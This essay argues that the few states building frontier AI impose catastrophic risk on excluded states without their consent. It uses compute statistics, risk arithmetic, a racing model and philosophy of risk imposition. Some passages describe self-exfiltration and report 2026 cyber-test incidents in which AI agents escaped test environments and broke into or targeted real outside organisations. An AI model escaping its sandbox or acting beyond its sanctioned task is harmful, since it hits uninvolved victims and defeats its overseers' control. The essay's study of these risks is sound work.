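# Catastrophic AI risk imposed on states that have no say in its development

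## What a two-tier AI regime is, and the argument that turns it around

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that companies have built or are building at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these systems, and some proposals would deliberately keep that number small. A two-tier regime is an arrangement, whether agreed or just existing in practice, in which a few states, called permitted states, continue to build frontier AI and the rest do not. An excluded state neither builds frontier AI nor has a formal part in decisions about it. A middle power is an excluded state with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to put pressure on the permitted states.

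Those who favour two tiers want few builders because they think this reduces catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Many who fear it are thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Critics of the two-tier approach reply that the remaining builders are then the main source of the danger, and that they impose it on people who never agreed to it.

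### Who builds frontier AI, and why most states cannot

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 "notable" new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. France, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. The count uses a hand-picked database that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Models can qualify by being highly cited or historically important, so "notable" is a looser category than "frontier". Poleg's *Data Dashboard* charts the same database up to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

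Companies built 87 of the 95 models in the Stanford count, led by OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11). "Permitted state" is therefore shorthand. The US and Chinese governments mostly leave building frontier AI to firms under their jurisdiction, and could forbid those firms from building it.

Most others can't afford to compete. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew as much power as about 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 such machines. Hardware costs had been doubling every year. If that continued, the leading machine of late 2026 would cost somewhat over $20 billion. Skilled people are also scarce. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, looked at more than 10,000 authors with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and found that three-quarters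 worked for American or Chinese employers, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026).

A rich government could perhaps find $20 billion, but it would still need the chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading one. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped exports to most other countries, but its successor rescinded the cap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves 18% for everyone else. Only 32 countries host the data centres that advanced AI development needs, according to a University of Oxford analysis cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Some chips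 reach China despite the export controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

No treaty lists the states that may build frontier AI or obliges the others to abstain. Capability, chips and policy produced the present division, and the policy is largely American export law. This matters for the moral argument because a state that cannot afford a data centre, a state whose supplier has cut it off and a state that has promised to refrain have different complaints.

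France and Britain fit neither tier neatly. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it, and Stanford HAI's tally of companies lists its models under Google. France has Mistral, which trains its own general-purpose models. Neither country has computing power on the American scale. In May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China 15%, leaving about a tenth for everyone else, and Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* calls France's role marginal. *Digital swing states*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, lists both countries among the powers that cannot manage frontier AI alone. They are in the same position as the middle powers when it comes to who decides about the largest training runs, though they are insiders in the meetings where governments write principles for AI.

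### How far the exclusion goes

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) provides the best-known measure of who attends those meetings. It is the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the Secretary-General convened in 2023. The group checked which of the 193 member states had joined each of seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Seven states had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 had joined at least one, and 118 had joined none.

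The seven initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). The gap runs along familiar lines:

| UN regional group | States in none of the seven | States in the group |
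|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The count is limited because joining meant only endorsing a text, and the sample leaves out the UN's own instruments, including a General Assembly resolution on AI that passed unanimously in March 2024. The sample also includes a statement by G7 ministers, which guaranteed that no state outside the G7 would score seven out of seven. The figure of 118 states that joined none is more reliable, since a single endorsement was enough to take a state off that list.

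Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, responding to the group's draft, called the case for a governance deficit "thin" and said it was natural for the G7 to lead because AI had advanced most in those countries. The Advisory Body conceded that selectivity is understandable at an early stage. Both points explain how the gap arose, but they do little to answer a citizen of one of the 118 countries who asks when her government agreed to anything.

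A bigger problem with using the figure here is that it measures participation in talks about principles. None of the seven initiatives gives a signatory the power to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. Italy takes part in all seven and has no more control over what a Californian company trains next than a state that takes part in none. China, which does build frontier AI, is not among the seven states that take part in every initiative. Far more than 118 states have no control over frontier development.

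The figure of 118 absent countries is also dated. Governments drew on the group's recommendations in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 (OECD, 2025), and new UN bodies on AI followed a year later, although the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still gave the same number. ITU credits India and the African Union with an active part in the 2025 Paris summit but still finds over 100 countries without a meaningful voice. In September 2026, leaders from the European Union and 20 countries, including Kenya and Kazakhstan, called for control of frontier models. The United States and China stayed out and set up their own dialogue, which The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) likens to a telephone line between two capitals. More states now take part in the discussions, but this has not changed who can stop a training run.

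### The case for few builders

The argument for two tiers starts from the premise that the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of states building frontier AI. Suppose each of these states has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With *n* builders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ, which is about 2% for two builders and 9.6% for ten. The 1% figure is only illustrative, but each added builder raises the total risk for any figure between 0 and 100%. Since a catastrophe of this kind would not stop at a border, a farmer in Bolivia benefits as much as an engineer in Seattle from having two builders instead of ten.

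The sum leaves out a lot, most of which strengthens the case. A builder who fears being overtaken has a reason to cut testing short, so the risk that each builder runs probably rises with the number of rivals. More laboratories also give thieves more places to steal a model from, and more governments would have models that they might use against their enemies. Inspection gets harder too, because two or three parties can watch each other more closely than thirty can. Thirty is a plausible number if 32 countries already host suitable data centres.

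The argument is stronger for not requiring the permitted states to be wiser or better than the others, because it gives an excluded state a selfish reason to accept its place. The excluded state gives up a technology it most likely could not have built anyway, and in return its neighbours give it up too.

The case has weak points even apart from the question of consent. Two builders can race as hard as ten, and the two in question are rivals. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a more careful pace, but he also wants democracies to keep their lead over China. That view concerns who should be ahead, and only indirectly how many should build.

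The other worry is enforcement. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI expected the idea that any group of states could control AI to become less credible as the technology spreads, and argued that red lines will need global support to be enforceable. But it also noted that any given system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced systems get more expensive. A two-tier regime could therefore keep control of the most advanced systems for years while the previous year's spread beyond its control.

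### The reversal

The usual complaint about such arrangements is that it is unfair for some states to have the technology and others not. According to The Tribune, India has long argued that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the capability gap. The natural remedy is more builders, but anyone who accepts the sum above can reply that more builders would make everyone less safe, Indians included.

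The reversal accepts the sum and asks about what is left over. Going from ten builders to two takes the yearly risk in the example from 9.6% to 2%, and the permitted states produce the whole of that 2%. The better a two-tier regime works, the larger their share of the remaining danger. The case for two tiers compares many builders with few. The reversal compares few builders with none, or with few who must answer to someone else, and a person can consistently accept both. In numbered form it runs:

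1. The permitted states create most of the catastrophic risk that remains.
2. That risk falls on people outside the permitted states.
3. Those people have not consented to it.
4. Imposing such a risk on people without their consent or an adequate justification wrongs them.
5. The wrong entitles them to a share of control over the activity, or to an end of it.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, so evidence could overturn them. It could show, for instance, that most of the danger comes from secret projects in excluded states, or from people anywhere who misuse models that the permitted states have already released.

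Premise 3 is only partly factual. Records can show whether a government signed an agreement, but whether a government can consent for its people, and whether buying and using AI amounts to accepting the risk of building it, depend on what ought to count as consent. The premise is strong against today's division, which nobody asked the excluded states to approve, but it would be much weaker against a treaty they had freely ratified.

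Premises 4 and 5 are moral. Risk imposition means exposing someone to a chance of harm by one's own action, so if premise 4 is right, the wrong occurs even if no harm follows. Premise 4 resembles the no-harm rule in international law, under which a state must take care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. The rule requires due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts to prevent harm, not a guarantee that none occurs. Premise 5 resembles the all-affected principle in democratic theory, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it.

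The list has a gap because premise 4 applies only to risks that lack an adequate justification, and no premise states that this risk lacks one. Permitted states will offer the case for two tiers as their justification, but that case shows only why other states should stay out. To justify carrying on themselves, they need a further reason, such as the benefits of the technology or the fear that a rival would continue alone.

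A UN press release on the 2024 report, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, warned that AI's impacts "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". This warning covers premises 2 and 3, though it is about AI's effects in general. The report itself concentrated on near-term risks and took no position on how likely the darker futures are. The Advisory Body recommended several measures, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small UN office, but decided against proposing an international agency for the time being. One can evidently accept that people bear a risk without a say and still stop well short of premise 5.

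Premise 5 combines three claims, because "a share of control or an end" covers remedies that have little in common: oversight, a veto and a binding halt. Oversight is a right to be informed, to inspect and to be heard, but not to block anything. A veto is a power to block a specified step, such as a training run or a release. A binding halt is a legal ban on further frontier development for permitted and excluded states alike.

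A right to be heard, a veto and a halt may each need a different argument. Exposure to the risk can be enough to justify a right to be heard, but the permitted states may listen and then proceed anyway. A veto needs a reason why one exposed state should be able to overrule others that are just as exposed and want to go ahead. Its holder might also trade it for chips or access to models, which would leave the risk unchanged. A halt would end the activity, but it would also bind the excluded states, which would lose their own chance to build AI and any cures or growth the permitted states' systems might have brought them. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta could therefore reasonably demand oversight and still vote against a halt.

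## How much of the danger comes from the states that keep building

Premises 1 and 2 are that the permitted states create most of the remaining catastrophic risk and that this risk falls on people elsewhere. Testing them means asking how a disaster that began in a Tennessee data centre would harm someone in Lima, and how dangerous the excluded states would have been if they had also built frontier AI.

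### How harm leaves the builder's territory

Loss of control is the danger that depends least on where people live. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, gives self-exfiltration as one example in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). In self-exfiltration, an AI system hacks its way out of its developer's network to pursue its goal with less interference. It then needs an internet connection and rented or stolen computing power, which it can find in most countries. If two states kept building instead of ten, there would be fewer places where an escape could start. But the risk from those two would remain, and their systems are the most likely to escape because those states have the most computing power.

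A released model can cause harm wherever someone uses it. Brundage expects AI to replace much of the expertise and infrastructure that small groups would otherwise need to make biological weapons or carry out crippling cyberattacks. A model that is "good enough" for this may be well behind the frontier. Limiting the number of builders leaves fewer models to misuse, but one model is enough if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone can then copy it and remove its safeguards.

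Misuse is a difficult case for premise 1. Suppose a terrorist group in an excluded state makes a pathogen with the help of a model that an American or Chinese company released, and kills people with it. The risk would not exist without the release, and in that sense the permitted state created it. In the same sense, so did whoever sold the group its laboratory equipment, yet few people would call the seller the main source of the danger.

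Thieves can also spread a model that its developer meant to keep private. A two-tier regime gives them fewer targets, though each is worth more. Brundage cites researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who found that frontier companies were years away from reliably defending against sophisticated state attackers. Using a model without permission is easier than stealing it. According to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), in April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, through a supplier's systems. Such access is less serious than theft of the model's weights, because the developer can cut it off.

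Conflict between rival builders seems to be the danger that a two-tier regime reduces most. Going from ten builders to two cuts the number of pairs that could fight from 45 to one. But the remaining pair is the United States and China. Brundage worries about a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, and about a pre-emptive war, in which one state attacks because it thinks another is about to gain a decisive advantage. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is less alarmed. He thinks that even very advanced AI will not let a state destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, or block the retaliation, so neither side could safely invade the other. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a mistaken belief could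 also start a war.

A state can start a pre-emptive war without building AI. Russia, for instance, could fear that American AI was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, and a regime that barred Russia from developing AI while the United States continued would give it more reason to fear this. Restricting which states build AI therefore removes some dangers but may add to the risk of pre-emptive war.

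Premise 2 is easier to defend. Nearly four-fifths of humanity live outside the United States and China, so they would make up most of the dead if a catastrophe killed everyone. Lesser catastrophes would probably affect countries less evenly. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that weak state institutions and recurring armed conflict would make many poorer countries suffer more than the countries that develop the technology. Most of the harms they discuss, such as lost export income, repression and manipulation, may fall well short of catastrophe. They include human extinction as a possibility but don't estimate its probability.

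Americans and Chinese people also face the risk. The premise is only that outsiders bear it, so it would hold even if the citizens of the states building AI were in greater danger.

### What reached outsiders in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two American companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had harmed or targeted people and organisations with no part in the tests they were running. The tests all measured how well the models could hack.

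OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for users around the world. The intrusion lasted more than four days and also compromised accounts on four other online services, according to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*.

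The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations, in the earliest cases in April. In the most serious incident, the model accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code ran on 15 real computer systems, one of which belonged to a security company. On 27 July, Anthropic notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments it had been using, and it published its account three days later. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third.

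Anthropic named neither the organisations nor their countries, and it mentioned no government among those it had told. A minister in Brazil or Vietnam who read the post could not have known whether the victims were her own citizens.

The British case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The main targets were the maintainers of a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One of them spoke Danish, as Thubron notes. AISI told GitHub, worked with it to notify the users the agent had approached, and contacted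 other affected parties. The most serious attempts failed, and a human maintainer refused to accept the agent's code. In late October AISI still had no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

In the British case, the models were American, the tests ran on a British government body's systems, and at least one target spoke Danish. Britain has far less computing power than the United States and no control over what Anthropic trains, yet harmful activity came from a British laboratory because Britain was testing an American product. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Any excluded state that tests permitted states' models in this way could itself become a source of risk.

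In these incidents, harm spread beyond the laboratory and the victims learned of it only afterwards, but nothing close to a catastrophe occurred. Anthropic's models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. They were carrying out the exercise their testers had set, and in most cases wrongly treated everything they could reach as part of it. The Anthropic incidents were therefore closer to industrial accidents than to the rebellion people often associate with "loss of control". But some went unnoticed for about three months, so nobody could step in to stop them, and more capable agents could do much more in that time.

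### The arithmetic of restriction

How much a two-tier regime helps depends on what the excluded states would have added. The earlier sum can show this with a small extension. If *n* independent builders each carry a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If two states each build AI that carries an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.75%. With ten such states, it is 40.1%. If eight of the ten are latecomers whose weaker systems each carry only a 0.5% risk, the total is 1 − 0.95² × 0.995⁸, or 13.3%. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

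| Who builds | Latecomers at 5% each | Latecomers at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Two leaders and eight latecomers | 40.1% | 13.3% |
| Only the two leaders | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Only the eight latecomers | 33.7% | 3.9% |

The argument for two tiers is right that restriction lowers the total risk, which falls in both columns. If the latecomers are as dangerous as the leaders, keeping them out removes 30 percentage points of risk, while stopping the leaders would remove only about 6. If the latecomers are a tenth as dangerous, most of the risk comes from the leaders, and keeping the latecomers out removes only 3.5 points, while stopping the leaders would remove 9.4.

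Once the restriction works, premise 1 is true almost by definition, because only the permitted states can still cause a catastrophe by building. It is harder to judge which column is closer to reality, but for loss of control it is probably the right-hand one. Countries other than the United States and China have received less than a fifth of the AI computing power added since 2022, and the systems that people most fear losing control of are the most capable ones. Misuse is different because an older or smaller model may be good enough to help with a biological weapon. As such models get cheaper, a state that started late and carelessly published one could do as much damage as a leading state.

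The formula also assumes that the builders' failures are independent, which is doubtful. Frontier developers use much the same method. They train large neural networks on vast amounts of data and then improve them by trial and error, so a hidden flaw in the method may affect them all. In the extreme case, where the whole 5% is the chance of a flaw that would ruin any project, the total risk is 5% however many builders there are, and excluding some of them would not lower it.

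A mixture of shared and independent risk is more plausible. Suppose there is a 2.5% chance of a flaw common to all builders, and each builder adds enough independent risk that a single builder would carry a total risk of 5%. The total is then 7.4% with two builders and 24.8% with ten. Fewer builders still means less risk, but the gap between two and ten is 17 percentage points, down from 30 when all the risk is independent.

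### What racing does to the risk

Racing also breaks the independence assumption, because each builder's risk may depend on how many others there are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

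A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε/*n*, since the team wins one time in *n*. The teams stop cutting when the expected gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/*n*, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

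With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 90% with ten. The assumptions are far too crude for these figures to be forecasts. Enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*) appear only as a product, so halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount. Two teams are as dangerous as four with half the enmity, and if the enmity between the two were halved, they would take full precautions. A two-tier regime that leaves the United States and China as the only builders makes *n* as low as possible without a monopoly, but it may leave *e* very high.

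In one version of the model, more teams can make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only the weak ones skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams, 1.3% for five, and about 17% for ten. Adding teams lowers the risk only when capability matters much more than risk-taking. It never does so if all the teams know each other's capabilities, or if none of them knows even its own.

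In the race model with μ and *e* at 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 50% if they don't, because a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, saying that states that can see each other's progress are less likely to misjudge each other and stumble into a crisis. Both could be right, since she is concerned with war and the race model is about accidents. More openness between the United States and China might reduce the risk of war but also make a rushed launch more likely.

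The model has a single winner and a single possible disaster, whereas in reality several builders can each release dangerous systems. It also includes only the teams, which care about a disaster only because they would lose their own prize. Adding eight billion bystanders to the model would not change any team's choice. The excluded states' complaint is roughly that real builders disregard them in the same way.

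### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Nobody can measure *p*, so the discussion relies on surveys of opinion. One of the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. On one question, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About two-thirds still thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

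Other respondents were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment that results from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. A narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the figures are rough. Only about 15% of the invited researchers replied, and they did so in late 2023, well before the models involved in the 2026 incidents existed.

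The Forecasting Research Institute got lower estimates from a 2022 tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put it at 0.38%. The participants had months to debate the question but hardly changed their forecasts.

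The 5% from the survey is the researchers' estimate of the total risk from AI, whoever builds it, so it would be a mistake to use it as *p* in the formula. If that total comes from two equally dangerous, independent builders, each contributes about 2.5%. With ten such builders, each contributes about 0.5%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that such numbers are guesswork, because there is no record of similar events to count and no tested theory from which to derive a probability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as fast as organisations can absorb it, which would leave time to correct mistakes. Kreps thinks that artificial general intelligence, AI with human-like breadth, is 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage predicted in the same volume that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost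 every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

A simpler sceptical argument is that AI systems are not capable enough to do great harm even if they tried. Brundage expected this argument to stop holding soon, and the incidents of 2026 have weakened it, at least for hacking. Those incidents leave Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mostly intact, because breaking into a company with weak passwords is very far from disempowering humanity, and people who notice such break-ins can prepare for worse ones.

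Premise 1 does not depend on who is right about this, because it concerns the permitted states' share of the risk, not its size. The size does affect what anyone may demand, but even the superforecasters' 0.38%, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to about 30 million expected deaths. An excluded government that agrees with the optimists would still have grounds for complaint, unless it rejects putting numbers on such events at all.

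### Would restraint only hand the lead to a rival?

When permitted states are accused of being the main source of danger, they reply that if they stop, their rival will build the AI anyway and the world will be no safer.

When one state stops building, the total risk falls, provided its rival's own risk stays the same. If two builders each carry an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total falls from 9.75% to 5% when one of them stops. The total falls even if the remaining builder is the more reckless one. If the careful builder carries a 5% risk and the reckless one 10%, the total is 14.5% while both are building and 10% once the careful one stops.

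The reply is stronger if the danger comes only from whoever finishes first, as in the race model. Then a careful leader protects everyone by winning, and if it withdraws, the risk rises from 5% to 10%. But in the same model a builder without competitors gains nothing from cutting safety, so the rival would become careful once it was the only builder left. No one knows whether a real rival would do so. There is some evidence that competition affects safety, at least among companies. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that let them relax their safeguards if others did. He also reports that outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies had previously held some models back for many months.

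A lead is also hard to keep. If states can steal frontier models, as Brundage fears, a country that races to stay in front may also advance its rival's AI. Kreps worries instead that slowing down could prolong the dangerous period, when nobody knows how close the others are. But her argument depends on governments being able to see roughly how far their rivals have got, and a race gives them a strong reason to hide their progress.

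The United States and China can each say that the other would build it anyway, so each continues because the other does. This is a decent argument against stopping alone but a poor one against stopping together, provided that each side can check on the other. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*. The obstacle to a joint slowdown is a prisoner's dilemma, as Kreps says of openness about AI, because the side that keeps its word loses out if the other cheats.

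The remaining part of the reply is that a rival's victory would be terrible even without a catastrophe. In the race model's terms, the permitted states have a high *e*. The American government may think Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as a disaster, and the Chinese government may think the same of American dominance. Many excluded states have no strong preference. Bolivia may see little difference between an American lead and a Chinese one, and would give up either for a lower risk of catastrophe. Taiwan or Japan would probably disagree, and might accept more risk from American laboratories to avoid a Chinese lead. So the reply can give a permitted state's allies a reason to accept the danger, but it gives very little reason to countries that don't mind who wins.

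## When exposing others to a risk wrongs them

Premise 4 is that exposing people to a catastrophic risk wrongs them unless they have consented or the risk has an adequate justification. Hardly any philosopher accepts the stricter principle that imposing any risk without consent violates someone's rights, because it would forbid everyday activities. Drivers put pedestrians at a small risk without asking them, and an airliner can crash into the house of someone who has never flown. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson observed in *Imposing Risks* (1986) that even lighting a gas stove to make coffee exposes the neighbours to a tiny chance of an explosion.

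A risk can wrong someone even if no harm follows. If a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins it, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, he wrongs her even if the gun doesn't fire and she never wakes. The size of the risk isn't the only difference between him and the driver, because it would still be outrageous to do this for fun with a revolver that had a million chambers. His reason for imposing the risk also matters, as does whether she benefits from it.

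### One in a thousand a year

Suppose the permitted states' AI projects carry a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years. The figure is invented, though many AI researchers would call it low. Spread evenly over the decade, it gives every person alive about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed each year.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial hazards, published limits for such risks in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. The risk in the AI example is ten times this limit. It equals the HSE's limit for workers, 1 in 1,000, which applies to people in dangerous trades who chose the job and are paid for it.

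The ten-year risk would have to be no more than about 0.1% to stay within the public limit. The HSE would still expect the operator to reduce it further wherever reasonably practicable, and regards a risk as broadly acceptable only at about 1 in a million a year. Under its separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once, a single industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of killing 50 or more people. The catastrophe in the AI example is five times as likely as that and would kill eight billion people.

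Roads are a useful comparison because nearly everyone accepts them. Crashes kill about 1,600 people a year in Great Britain, or roughly 1 in 40,000 of the population. Most of the dead were drivers, riders or passengers, so the imposed part of the risk is lower than 1 in 40,000.

The HSE wrote its limits for refineries and power stations, where engineers have records of past failures, while the 1% for AI is a guess, and a different guess can change the result. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the public limit, though some 50 times the level that the HSE calls broadly acceptable. So an excluded state cannot settle the matter by citing the British limit alone. But a 1% risk over a decade, though it sounds small, is far above what a cautious regulator lets a factory impose on its neighbours.

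### Crossing a boundary and paying for it

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick described a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked whether they might sometimes cross it without consent if they pay compensation. Allowing this is attractive because drivers cannot find and negotiate with every pedestrian they might endanger.

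Nozick had two reasons for not allowing people to cross others' boundaries whenever they can pay compensation. If anyone may break your arm provided he pays, everyone will fear it, and nobody compensates the people who were afraid but whose arms were never broken. Compensation also covers only the victim's loss, so the crosser keeps all the gain, which the two would have divided in a voluntary deal. Roughly, Nozick would prohibit acts that spread fear or that the person responsible could not pay for, and allow many lesser risks if the people exposed to them are compensated.

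Extinction makes that condition impossible to meet. After a fatal crash, a court can order the driver's insurer to pay the widow, but if AI kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Nozick saw that a rule which permits an act only with compensation in effect forbids the act when nobody can be compensated, as with human extinction. Lasting loss of human control would leave survivors, but probably none who could make the responsible state pay. Even for a catastrophe that killed ten million people, compensation at $1 million a life would come to $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year.

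The builders could also draw on Nozick's theory. He thought that when a society forbids someone a common and important activity because it is unusually dangerous when he does it, it owes him compensation for the disadvantage. His example was an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. He did not extend this to people who want to play Russian roulette on others, and the two sides dispute whether frontier AI is more like driving or more like Russian roulette. An excluded state could also cite the example of the epileptic if the permitted states barred it from building AI on the ground that it would be careless.

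### Paying for the risk itself

The philosopher David McCarthy argued in *Liability and Risk* (1996) that whoever imposes a risk should be liable for the risk itself, and so may owe compensation even if no harm occurs. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), he defended a general right that others not impose risks of harm on us.

Thomson was wary of so general a right, since lighting a stove would go against it. But her distinction between infringing and violating a right makes it less absurd. You infringe a right when you do something its holder has a claim that you not do, and you violate it if you also lack sufficient justification. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin to survive. He infringes the owner's right without violating it, and he should pay for the broken window. Similarly, the coffee drinker infringes a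 very weak right of her neighbours for a modest but sufficient reason.

On this view, people exposed to the risk have a strong claim against the permitted states, because the possible harm is death and a 1 in 1,000 chance of it each year is high. Those states would need an equally strong reason to impose the risk, and would owe something even if they had one. If a life is worth $1 million, the price of the risk is $1,000 per person per year. For the roughly 6.5 billion people outside the United States and China, the total is $6.5 trillion a year, or around 6% of the world economy. The $1 million figure is arbitrary, and American regulators use a much higher one.

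Compensation paid in advance reaches people while they are alive to spend it, whereas a catastrophe may leave no survivors to compensate. It is less clear that payment gives a state the right to keep imposing the risk. Many people would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for $1,000, but hardly anyone would accept certain death for $1 million. Paying a price the state sets alone also differs from paying one the other side has agreed to.

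In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, but they ask that people exposed to the risk share in the gains. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Anyone's superintelligence project would put her at risk, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if the project succeeds. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for probable harm, especially when later compensation would be impossible because the victims would be dead or the culprit bankrupt.

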